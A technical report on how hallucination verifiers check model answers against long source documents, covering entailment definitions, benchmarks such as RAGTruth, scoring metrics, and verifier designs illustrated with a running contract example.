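# Detecting hallucinations in answers grounded in long documents: how verifiers are built, trained and scored

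## What it means to check an answer against a source

People use language models to answer questions about documents they have no time to read, such as contracts and company policies. Many systems that do this use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches the relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. The model can still make claims that the text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A verifier is a model that looks for hallucinations by judging whether a given source supports a given answer.

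Take a 30-page contract between a software supplier and one of its customers. Someone at the customer's office asks a model how much notice the company has to give if it wants to leave, and gets this back:

> Either party may end the contract by giving 30 days' notice. The notice must be in writing and takes effect on the day it is sent. The supplier then refunds any unused fees.

Those three sentences make four claims. Clause 14, on page 19, lets either party leave on 30 days' written notice, so the claims about the 30 days and about writing are supported. The same clause contradicts the claim about the day of sending, because the notice takes effect when the other side receives it. The claim about the refund is baseless, because nothing in the thirty pages deals with refunds. Contradicted and baseless claims both count as unsupported, and a verifier should flag both.

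A baseless claim takes more work to catch than a contradicted one. A single clause can contradict a claim, but showing that the refund is baseless requires checking the whole contract. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical example, a claim about 30 days' notice where the relevant clause is deep in the file. It gives the usual length of a contract as 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

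### Support is not truth

If the supplier does refund every customer who leaves, the refund claim is true but still unsupported, because nothing in the contract supports it. Conversely, if the two companies agreed by letter last spring to change the notice period to 60 days, and the verifier doesn't have that letter, "30 days" is false even though the contract supports it.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a simple test of whether a source supports a claim. The checker puts "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the resulting sentence. If a contract lets either party leave on 30 days' notice but does not promise refunds, "According to the contract, either party may leave on 30 days' notice" passes, while "According to the contract,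 the supplier refunds unused fees" fails. The test deliberately does not cover whether the claim is factual, and the quality of the source is left to a separate check.

Some researchers have wanted a less strict rule. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about a candidate for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improve the summary. But their annotators found that over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Those models were far weaker than today's, so I don't expect the figure to hold now.

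A better argument for strictness is that anyone can open the document to settle a dispute about whether it supports an answer. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The terms vary between plans and change over time, so the customer needs the answer in the current policy.

### Entailment

The technical name for support is entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set out the working definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005): a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis's meaning from that of the text. The text has to entail the whole hypothesis, so "The notice must be in writing and takes effect on the day it is sent" fails if the source supports only half of it.

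The definition depends on human judgement, and people sometimes disagree. Two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the PASCAL pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. They also told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. Later definitions, such as the one in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, made this explicit by requiring only that a reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

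Philosophers found problems with that definition. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues note that anyone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most probably lost, yet the text doesn't establish that he did. Their revised definition requires a typical reader to be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is likely. Likewise, a reader who knows the software trade might well expect a refund, but the contract would give no grounds for expecting one.

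They also observe that entailment depends on the reader, since a chemist can draw inferences from a formula that a layman can't. The same presumably goes for lawyers reading contracts. They observe, too, that adding text can remove an entailment. Suppose a schedule on page 27 extends the notice period to 90 days during the first year. Clause 14 alone entails that either party may always leave on 30 days' notice, but the full contract does not. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) labelled 17 fixed statements against each of 607 real non-disclosure agreements as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. Exceptions of this kind were part of what made the task hard.

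Yu and colleagues use the same three labels, with "baseless" for "not mentioned". *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) instead groups contradicted, absent and weakly implied claims as "not fully supported", and uses "inconclusive" when the source is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Older papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, which are similar but not equivalent to "contradicted" and "baseless". Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source, whether or not the source contradicts the result.

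### Four ways to count one answer

Annotators can attach labels to a whole response, to each sentence, to each claim or to each token. The contract answer looks quite different depending on which they choose. (The last row counts whole words, for simplicity.)

| Unit | Items | Unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Claim | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Word | 33 | 8 | 24% |

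The response row follows Yu and colleagues' rule that one unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer. In the claim row, each claim has to make sense by itself before anybody can check it. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can verify until someone fills in that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence is about the release of his first solo album. Here "the notice" has to become "a notice ending the contract". A claim can also contain smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson split "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" into the purchases and the reason for them, and require support for both.

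For the word row, annotators mark spans, the exact stretches of words that are unsupported. The table assumes they marked the single word "sent" and the whole last sentence. Another annotator could just as reasonably mark "takes effect on the day it is sent" instead of just "sent", which would raise the count of unsupported words from 8 to 15. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that pools several span-labelled datasets, lists ambiguous span boundaries among the field's open problems.

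A class ratio, the proportion of supported to unsupported examples, means little unless the reader knows whether each example is a response, a token or some other unit. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses a corpus in which 43% of responses contain a hallucination but only 5.6% of tokens belong to one. The median hallucinated span is five tokens long. *BALTO* (2026) reports a wider gap in a pilot study that sampled responses from a small open model in groups of eight. There, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one hallucinated response, but hallucinated tokens made up only 2.77% of a response on average.

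### Natural corpora and altered examples

A natural corpus consists of unedited model answers that annotators label by whether the source supports them. Researchers don't set the class ratio, which depends on which models wrote the answers and what they were asked to write. Where hallucinations are rare, annotators must read a lot of sound text to find a few errors.

To make an altered example, someone edits a text with a known label so that the label changes. Replacing "30 days" with "60 days" in the contract answer turns a supported claim into a contradicted one, and deleting clause 14 from the contract makes the original claim baseless. The maker can also choose the mix of labels. Liu and colleagues, for example, inserted errors into half of the responses in their long-document test set. But Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who imposed an even split of true and false pairs, warned that scores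 on their data would not directly predict performance in a real application, where the mix is different. Inserted errors may also differ from the ones models make unprompted.

### RAGTruth

That last worry is one reason Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, the natural corpus researchers keep returning to. Its three tasks are answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews (data-to-text writing), and summarizing news stories. Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 inputs, for a total of 17,790 responses.

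Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. Two annotators marked each response independently, with a third review where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, as expected given how loose span boundaries are. Each span was labelled as an evident or subtle conflict with the source, or as an evident or subtle baseless addition. In one evident conflict, the source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and the model wrote 20 to 32.

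In the corpus, a detail that the source does not mention counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, though an extra tag lets users treat such cases differently. Annotators also marked a claim as baseless if the model treated an empty field as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant had no wifi when the wifi field was blank.

In total, 43.1% of responses contain at least one marked span, but the share varies widely by task and model. It is 68.6% for data-to-text writing and about 30% for the other two tasks. Across models, it ranges from roughly 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B. Baseless additions are far more common than conflicts.

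*CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for token-level scoring, and RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the examples in *SHAM-Bench*. However, Yu and colleagues re-annotated part of RAGTruth and found errors that the original labels had missed. Its texts are also short. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) measured a mean of 801 tokens and a maximum of 2,632. The 30-page contract would be several times longer than any text in RAGTruth.

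### Scoring the verdicts

When a verifier judges an item, one of four things happens. If the item is unsupported, the verifier has either caught it or missed it. If the item is supported, the verifier has either falsely flagged it or correctly passed it. Three standard scores follow, with "unsupported" as the positive class, the thing the verifier is trying to find:

- Precision = caught / (caught + falsely flagged). Of everything the verifier flagged, how much deserved it?
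- Recall = caught / (caught + missed). Of everything unsupported, how much did the verifier find?
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This average stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier can't make up for terrible precision with perfect recall.

Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to find the hallucinations in their test set, and at the response level it reached a precision of 46.9%, a recall of 97.9% and an F1 of 63.4%. The test set has 2,700 responses, and by the counts in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) 943 of them contain a hallucination. From that one can work back to approximate numbers for each outcome:

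| | Unsupported responses | Supported responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo flagged | 923 caught | 1,045 falsely flagged |
| GPT-4-turbo passed | 20 missed | 712 correctly passed |

It missed almost nothing, but it also flagged about 59% of the responses that were fine. This over-flagging would soon lead an office manager to stop reading its warnings. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth itself, did better, with 76.9% precision and 80.7% recall.

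The opposite fault is over-acceptance, passing claims that the source does not support, and plain accuracy can hide it. A verifier that approved every response in the RAGTruth test set would be right 65% of the time but would catch no unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy and some other scores account for this. Plain accuracy is even more misleading when counted by token, since about 94% of the tokens in the corpus are supported. Koreeda and Manning found a similar problem in their contract data, where contradictions are rare. One of their stronger models had an F1 of 0.83 at recognising entailed statements and 0.36 at recognising contradicted ones, which they attributed to the uneven labels.

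People sometimes call a verifier's tendency to approve answers sycophancy, though that may not be the right word. The first question is whether the training data cause it. If most of the training examples are supported answers, the verifier may learn to approve answers by default instead of checking them against the source.

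## How verifiers are built

If a verifier doesn't process the passage needed to check an answer, its verdict will depend on its training. Verifiers differ considerably in how much of a long source they process and in what form, so this report covers their designs before the effects of training data.

### Scoring chunks and taking the maximum

Many verifiers are built on an entailment classifier, a small model that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). Most of these classifiers are encoders, models that turn text into numbers instead of generating more text. The classic encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, can process at most 512 tokens, so a 30-page contract of 20,000 tokens is about forty times too long for them.

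SummaC, a method from 2022 for checking summaries, deals with this by cutting the source into sentences or paragraphs. It compares the claim with every piece and keeps the best result. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a later family of verifiers, gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

score(claim) = the maximum, over all chunks, of E(chunk, claim)

Here E is the classifier's estimate that the chunk entails the claim. Suppose the software cuts the contract into 50 chunks of 400 tokens and flags any claim that scores below 0.5. The four claims in the answer might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

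| Claim | Score on the chunk with clause 14 | Best score on any other chunk | Maximum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either party may leave on 30 days' notice | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 | supported |
| The notice must be in writing | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.94 | supported |
| The notice takes effect on the day it is sent | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | unsupported |
| The supplier refunds unused fees | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | unsupported |

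All four verdicts are right, and they took 200 comparisons by a small, cheap model.

Suppose instead that clause 14 lets either party leave "on expiry of the Notice Period", and a list of definitions on page 2 sets the Notice Period at 30 days. The chunk with clause 14 gives no number, and the chunk with the definition doesn't mention leaving. Neither chunk alone entails the claim about 30 days, so both scores are low. The maximum is therefore low too, and the verifier flags a claim that the contract supports.

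An exception, such as the schedule on page 27 that extends the notice period in the first year, causes the opposite error, in which the verifier accepts a false claim. The claim that either party may *always* leave on 30 days' notice still scores high against the chunk containing clause 14, and the rule accepts any claim that scores high against at least one chunk.

Long sources also give the classifier more chances to be wrong. If it mistakenly finds support for the refund claim in 1% of chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly accept the claim about 5% of the time with five chunks and about 40% of the time with fifty. Real mistakes are surely not independent, since a clause about fees is more likely to mislead the classifier than a clause about arbitration, but more chunks still make a wrong acceptance more likely.

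More complex ways of combining the scores don't solve the problem of split evidence, because the classifier still scores each chunk separately. One version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small learned layer that uses the whole distribution of scores. Metropolitansky and Larson averaged the highest few scores from AlignScore, a verifier that uses chunks of about 350 tokens, but on both of their datasets no average beat the highest score alone.

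Giving the classifier more text at once helps. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) used much larger chunks because several separate sentences may be needed to support one claim. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from separate passages. With the maximum rule, the classifier returned "neutral" on every chunk for claims that joined two facts, and the system wrongly blocked 11% of sound claims. Joining the chunks into one text before scoring reduced that to 6%, the largest effect of any setting the paper examined. This only works if the joined text fits into the classifier.

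Another fix is to score contradictions as well as support. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which makes up to 31 overlapping chunks of different sizes. It takes the highest entailment score for the claim and subtracts the highest contradiction score, which may come from a different chunk. In the contract, the schedule on page 27 would count against the claim about 30 days. A clause that gives 60 days' notice of price rises might also count against it, if the classifier treats the clause as a contradiction even though it concerns something else. Even a sixteenth of the contract is 1,250 tokens, which is too long for an encoder with a 512-token limit.

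### Retrieving the evidence first

Deepchecks, a company that evaluates applications built on language models, keeps the small encoder and tries to choose its reading better. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe the system in six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens.
2. Discard greetings, titles and other text that makes no factual claim, using a small classifier.
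3. Split the source into chunks.
4. For each claim, retrieve the most relevant chunks, as many as fit into 512 tokens beside the claim.
5. Score each pairing of claim and chunk for entailment.
6. Combine the scores into one, giving low scores extra weight so that one bad claim can sink the answer.

Step 1 splits text without rewriting it, so it would probably leave the sentence "The notice must be in writing and takes effect on the day it is sent" whole. If only one half of that sentence were false, the system would flag the true half too.

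A version of the system built from publicly available parts reached an F1 of 0.72 at detecting RAGTruth responses that contain a hallucination. Deepchecks' current version, which has better chunking and retrieval and a proprietary entailment model, reaches 0.83, a strong result for a system that was not trained on RAGTruth. In the comparison by Gerner and colleagues, only RAG-HAT scored higher, at 0.84, and it is a much larger model that was trained on the corpus. Several changes, some of them private, produced the improvement from 0.72 to 0.83, so nobody outside the company can tell how much retrieval contributed.

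Deepchecks' system had its lowest F1 on data-to-text writing, 0.72 against 0.90 for question answering. Every other method in the comparison did best on data-to-text writing, which was also the task with the most hallucinations. Gerner and colleagues suspect that structured records are hard to split into sensible chunks and that the system's training data included too few of them.

Retrieval also makes it harder to interpret a verdict that a claim is baseless. When the system finds no support for the refund claim, the contract may not mention refunds, or the retriever may have picked the wrong chunks, and the verdict is the same in both cases. The system can take only a few chunks per claim because it has room for only 512 tokens. Gerner and colleagues name this as a weakness, especially for messy real documents.

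### Encoding the parts and combining them

The verifier in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) cuts both the source and the answer into chunks of fixed length. A BERT-type encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole chunk. An attention layer then compares the vectors with one another and learns which ones matter, and a final layer merges them into a single verdict on the answer.

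Splitting the document into chunks greatly reduces computation. An ordinary encoder compares every token with every other, so 20,000 tokens require 400 million comparisons. Forty chunks of 512 tokens require about 10.5 million comparisons within the chunks and 1,600 between the vectors. One such layer could in theory handle 512 chunks, or about 262,000 tokens, but the team tested nothing near that length.

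This design can in principle connect a definition on page 2 with a clause on page 19. But it compresses each chunk into a vector, which may lose details such as whether a notice takes effect when sent or when received. It also gives one verdict for the whole answer, without indicating which sentence is wrong.

To test the verifier, Liu, Halder and colleagues took book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens, with summaries written by experts, and had GPT-4o insert an error into about half of the summaries. They compared their model with GPT-4o-mini, which judged each summary from a single prompt, and with RefChecker, which uses GPT-4o-mini to extract claims and check them one by one. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of unsupported summaries that the verifier catches and the percentage of supported ones that it passes, so random guessing would score about 50%.

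| | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 52.1% | 51.2% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1% | 78.7% | 57.4% | 0.79 |
| Their model | 54.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 18.62 |

These figures are inconsistent. Errors were present in 52% of the test summaries, so a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73.2% imply a balanced accuracy of about 54%, not 67%. A verifier that flagged every summary would have a precision of 52%. It is therefore unclear how far ahead of GPT-4o-mini the model is, or whether either was much use on this test. The speed advantage of more than twenty times is clearer. The test also compares a model trained on summaries with exactly this kind of error with a small language model from 2024 that had no such training. Liu, Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier needs retraining for each new domain.

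### Marking the unsupported words

LettuceDetect, the verifier that Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth, labels individual tokens. It joins the source, question and answer into one input for its encoder, ModernBERT, and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It then merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. Training measures errors only on the answer tokens, since the source and question have nothing to label.

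For the contract answer, LettuceDetect would ideally mark "sent" and, separately, the whole last sentence. A reader could then see which words to distrust, though LettuceDetect wouldn't identify clause 14 as the reason. It checks the whole answer in one pass through a small model, however many claims the answer makes.

The thirty-page contract is too long for LettuceDetect, however. Kovács and Recski set its limit at 4,096 tokens, which is about six pages of the contract and half of what ModernBERT can take. If the software simply drops the rest, LettuceDetect will judge the answer without clause 14, and even the 30 days, which that clause supports, will have no support in the remaining text. Encoders that read 32,000 tokens now exist and would fit all thirty pages.

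On RAGTruth's own test set, the larger LettuceDetect model reaches 80.4% precision and 78.1% recall on whole responses. Yu and colleagues ran it on 408 RAGTruth responses in which annotators had found many more errors on a second pass. Against these stricter labels, precision rose to 92.1% but recall fell to 23.3%, probably because LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels and so learned not to flag the kinds of error that the first annotators had ignored.

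The method is easy to adapt to other languages. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic. It uses a language model to write hallucinated answers with labels for each token, then trains a small multilingual encoder on them.

### Checking one claim at a time

MiniCheck takes a document and a single claim and estimates whether the document supports the claim. Its first versions are small models trained partly on synthetic examples. Those based on RoBERTa and DeBERTa split the document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 400 tokens, so they can miss support that is spread across a long source. A later version with 7 billion parameters accepts much longer chunks. Metropolitansky and Larson used chunks of about 32,000 tokens with it, so a long contract can fit in a single chunk.

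On short sources, a small MiniCheck model comes close to much bigger models. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several verifiers on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck scored 0.827 and GPT-4o scored 0.840 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck was also much faster and cheaper to run.

A verifier of this sort receives the claim without the rest of the answer. If a contract requires several kinds of notice, "The notice must be in writing" is ambiguous on its own. The verifier could mistake a clause that allows notice of a late payment by telephone for a contradiction, even if the sentence refers to a different notice. The usual solution is to have a language model rewrite each sentence so that it stands alone, but that requires an extra call per sentence, and the rewriting model can introduce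 mistakes.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) skip the rewriting in *ContextCheck*. Their verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with further training, reads the source, the sentence it is judging and all the sentences before it in the answer. In their example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography, and adds, "Its body is made of titanium." The verifier needs the earlier sentences to tell that "its" refers to the Stellar Pro, which the product specifications list as titanium.

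Yin and colleagues trained one version of their verifier to give only a label and another to reason first. They tested both on sentences that depend on earlier ones, taken from summaries of interviews and council meetings. They had GPT-5 rewrite each test sentence to stand alone, and counted a verdict only if the verifier was consistent on the original and the rewritten sentence. The table gives macro F1 in percent, and its last column is the average over 14 older datasets of self-contained sentences.

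| | Interviews | Council meetings | Self-contained sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 78.3 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| HallOumi, which labels a whole answer at once | 80.1 | 79.7 | 70.5 |
| ContextCheck, label only | 91.4 | 92.2 | 73.2 |
| ContextCheck, reasoning first | 88.0 | 88.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 75.7 |

The earlier sentences account for only part of ContextCheck's large lead in the first two columns. When Yin and colleagues removed them from both training and testing, the label-only version fell from 92.2 to 88.6 on council meetings, still nearly nine points above HallOumi. Most of the lead must come from elsewhere, probably from the training data, because the same procedure produced the training examples and both test sets. On the older datasets, where its training data gives it less of an advantage, ContextCheck is less than one point ahead of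 its best rival of similar size. GPT-4.1's scores are also somewhat suspect, because it was one of the models whose unanimous votes decided the test labels.

The stronger reason to skip the rewriting is that it saves computation. On 623 test sentences, the label-only version took 317 seconds on one graphics processor. A pipeline that used a small program to replace pronouns with what they refer to, followed by a separate 8-billion-parameter verifier, took 340 seconds and scored 19 points lower. Using a language model to rewrite every sentence would double the number of calls.

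### Checking locally, then globally

Yu and colleagues designed RT4CHART for cases where the maximum rule fails. A language model first splits the answer into standalone claims without seeing the source, so that the source can't influence their wording. The software cuts the source into windows of 25 sentences, each overlapping the next by 10. Then a language model, GPT-4o-mini by default, labels every claim against every window as entailed, contradicted or baseless.

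A fixed rule merges these local labels. If any window contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted. Otherwise, it counts as supported if at least one window entails it, and as provisionally baseless if none does. The language model then reads the whole source and decides again. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the model gets a pointer to that window and checks whether the surrounding text changes the meaning. Otherwise, it searches the source without a pointer.

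This procedure should give the right result for both of the awkward contracts. In one, clause 14 mentions only "the Notice Period", so no window entails the 30 days, but the second reading can connect the clause with the definition on page 2. In the other, a schedule extends the period to 90 days, and the second reading can find that exception. Yu and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the seven days. No window holds all three sentences, so every local label is "baseless", and only the second reading produces the label "entailed".

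If the contract has 600 sentences, it yields 40 windows. Four claims then require 160 local checks and four readings of the full text, roughly ten times as much reading as going through the contract once. On RAGTruth's much shorter sources, checking an answer cost about one US cent.

On the 408 re-annotated responses, the second reading raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% and barely changed precision. On a larger set of 2,675, overall F1 was 0.845 with or without it, but it made the system much better at recognising baseless claims. RAGTruth's sources are short enough that related evidence is seldom far apart, so these results may understate how much a second reading would help with a long contract.

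Increasing the window size from 15 sentences to 25, with the overlap kept at 10, raised precision on the larger set from 63.6% to 77.2%. Recall also rose slightly. This is what one would expect if narrow windows separate sentences that belong together, and it suggests that the second reading doesn't fully correct the problem.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the source and the answer and asked it directly for the unsupported spans. On whole responses, it scored an F1 of 0.727, against 0.776 for the full system. At locating the unsupported words, it scored 0.081, against 0.404. Splitting the answer into claims therefore helped a little with judging whole responses and much more with locating the unsupported words. Liu, Halder and colleagues had been more pessimistic about claim-splitting after RefChecker did worse than a direct prompt on book chapters. The two experiments used the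 same small model, but the sources differed in length and RefChecker has no local windows, so the results don't strictly conflict.

RT4CHART typically fails in two ways. It can miss a change in certainty, for example when the source says a fraternity could sue only if it proved damages, and the answer says the fraternity has no damages to prove. It also tends to flag too many claims when the source repeats itself or contains small inconsistencies, which is common in long contracts.

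### Tracing a claim through several steps

Some systems never show the whole document to the model that writes the answer. For a long book, a model may summarise each section, then summarise the summaries, and write the final text from those. An error made at any step can carry into later ones. Metropolitansky and Larson built VeriTrail to find where the error began.

VeriTrail takes one claim from the finished text and traces it backwards, starting with the texts the model used to write that final version. A language model selects the sentences in them that bear on the claim, then gives a verdict. VeriTrail then repeats this with the texts those were written from, and so on back to the original document. Suppose an answer about the contract includes a refund, and the chapter summaries mention the refund, but the clause summaries they were written from don't. The model must have invented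 the refund while writing the chapter summaries.

The language model selects evidence by returning sentence numbers, and the software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence. The evidence therefore always consists of real sentences, although the model may still pick the wrong ones.

A setting called q adjusts how readily VeriTrail flags claims, without retraining. It sets how many verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row VeriTrail needs before it stops searching. Setting q to 3 instead of 1 gives it a chance to find support in the original that a summary left out. Metropolitansky and Larson tested both settings on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, which averaged 118,000 tokens. With q = 1, VeriTrail caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of its flags were right. With q = 3, it caught 70.8%, and 75.6% of its flags were right.

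With q = 3, VeriTrail's macro F1 was 84.5%. Retrieving passages and asking GPT-4o about them gave 69.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 62.2%. GPT-4.1 Mini, which received each book whole, scored 60.7% and caught only 17.7% of the unsupported claims. VeriTrail has an advantage here because, unlike the others, it can use the intermediate summaries. Its main practical limitation is that it can trace a claim only if someone has kept those summaries.

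### Reasoning before the verdict

Newer verifiers often write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this. It reads a document and one claim, writes its reasoning, then labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated" with a short justification. It can take up to 32,768 tokens, so it could read the whole contract once for each of the four claims. The team trained it on pairs of responses to the same question, teaching it to prefer the one from a large model over the one from a very small model.

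On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labeled datasets, HalluGuard has an average balanced accuracy of 75.7%. The same model without HalluGuard's training scores 73.8%, GPT-4o scores 75.9%, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which doesn't write out any reasoning, scores 77.4%.

When Bergeron and colleagues switched off HalluGuard's reasoning, its average fell to 67.6% and its RAGTruth score dropped by 21.8 points. They take this as evidence that reasoning is critical, but all of HalluGuard's training examples included reasoning, so they were testing the model in a mode it was never trained for. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is fairer because they trained a separate version for each mode. The reasoning version scored 0.3 points higher on self-contained sentences but about 3.5 points lower on sentences that depend on context, and it took 50% longer to run. Reasoning did help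 with numbers and tables, where the model has to get intermediate steps right.

A justification is useful in itself because a person can check it. But HalluGuard's instructions require only a justification, not exact quotation, so the model can paraphrase clause 14 wrongly and sound just as convincing. RLSeek (2026) has to quote passages from the source. A simple text search can confirm that a quoted passage exists, which rules out invented evidence. The search can't confirm that the passage settles the question, and for a baseless claim such as the refund there is nothing to quote.

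Other reasoning verifiers mark spans. Developers have begun to train these by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates an answer and receives a reward based on its quality. RL4HS was the first to do this for spans. *SOPO* (2026) criticises the approach because a single reward has to reflect whether the model placed the span's boundaries correctly, whether it marked the complete error, and whether the marked text was unsupported at all. A low reward doesn't show which of these the model got wrong. *SOPO* also found that the reasoning tends to keep getting longer under such rewards, which makes an already slow kind of verifier slower.

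### What each design can and cannot see

| Design | Reads together | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks and maximum | One chunk and one claim | Support that sits in a single passage | Facts split between chunks; exceptions elsewhere |
| Retrieval, then entailment | A few retrieved chunks and one claim | Support in passages that resemble the claim | Whatever the retriever missed |
| Encoding parts and combining them | The whole source, one vector per chunk | Links between distant parts, in outline | Fine details lost in the vectors; which sentence is wrong |
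| Token classifier | Source, question and answer, up to a fixed limit | The exact words that lack support | Anything past the limit |
| Claim checker with preceding sentences | Source, one sentence and the answer so far | What "it" or "the notice" refers to | Source text that doesn't fit into the model |
| Local, then global checking | Each window, then the whole source | Scattered evidence and exceptions | Some shifts from "may" to "does" |
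| Tracing through steps | The texts behind each step | The step at which an error entered | Steps whose texts nobody kept |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Source and one claim, up to a fixed limit | Conclusions that take several steps | Whether its own justification is accurate |

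## Tests on long documents

A verifier can misjudge a claim about a long contract because the software cut off the relevant clause, because the verifier received the whole contract but missed the clause, or because it failed to connect two clauses many pages apart. These failures need different remedies. For example, a longer input limit doesn't help a verifier that misses a clause in the text it receives. Longer sources tend to make all three failures more likely, so few published tests can tell them apart.

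### Cutting off the evidence

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu and colleagues built a verifier that reads 32,000 tokens and compared it with LettuceDetect, which they ran with a limit of about 8,000. Both verifiers use ModernBERT as their encoder, so the team first had to extend its context length.

ModernBERT keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers that represent each token. It groups them in pairs and turns each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. The difference between two tokens' angles then encodes the distance between them. Past position 8,000, the slowest pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the encoder becomes unreliable. An existing method called YaRN divides these low frequencies by a scaling factor *s*:

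new frequency = old frequency / *s*

Extending the context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 requires an *s* of 4. A slow pair at position 32,000 then has the angle it used to have at position 8,000.

The encoder also needs training on long texts. In standard training, it learns to predict hidden words. Nearby words are usually enough for that, so the encoder learns to ignore distant ones. After this training, its predictions got much worse when the evidence was more than about 1,000 tokens away.

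Liu and colleagues therefore hid words that the encoder could recover only from far back. In their example, a text says early on that the Space Shuttle Discovery put the Hubble telescope into orbit. Thousands of tokens later the text repeats this, with the shuttle's name hidden. They also added a penalty to keep the new training from erasing what the encoder already knew:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

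Here wᵢ is one of the encoder's weights, wᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ measures how much the encoder's earlier abilities depend on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The result was better, but still far short of 32,000 tokens. The encoder could reliably use evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away and did poorly from about 4,000. In the 30-page contract, clause 14 is roughly 7,000 tokens before the start of the answer.

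For the main test, the team collected stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote responses based on these documents, and the team had errors inserted into half of the responses. The test set has 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens, and 320 of them were too long for LettuceDetect. The detailed scores come from the verifier's model card, *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector* (LLM Semantic Router Team, 2026). The last row can be calculated from the other two.

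| | 32,000-token verifier | LettuceDetect, cut at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.547 | 0.056 |
| F1 | 0.499 | 0.101 |
| Implied precision | about 0.46 | about 0.5 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these scores were calculated over tokens or whole responses. If they cover responses, the new verifier's precision of 0.46 is worse than flagging responses at random, which would give 0.5 because half of them contain errors. If they cover tokens, which seems more likely, 0.46 is respectable because only a small share of tokens are wrong.

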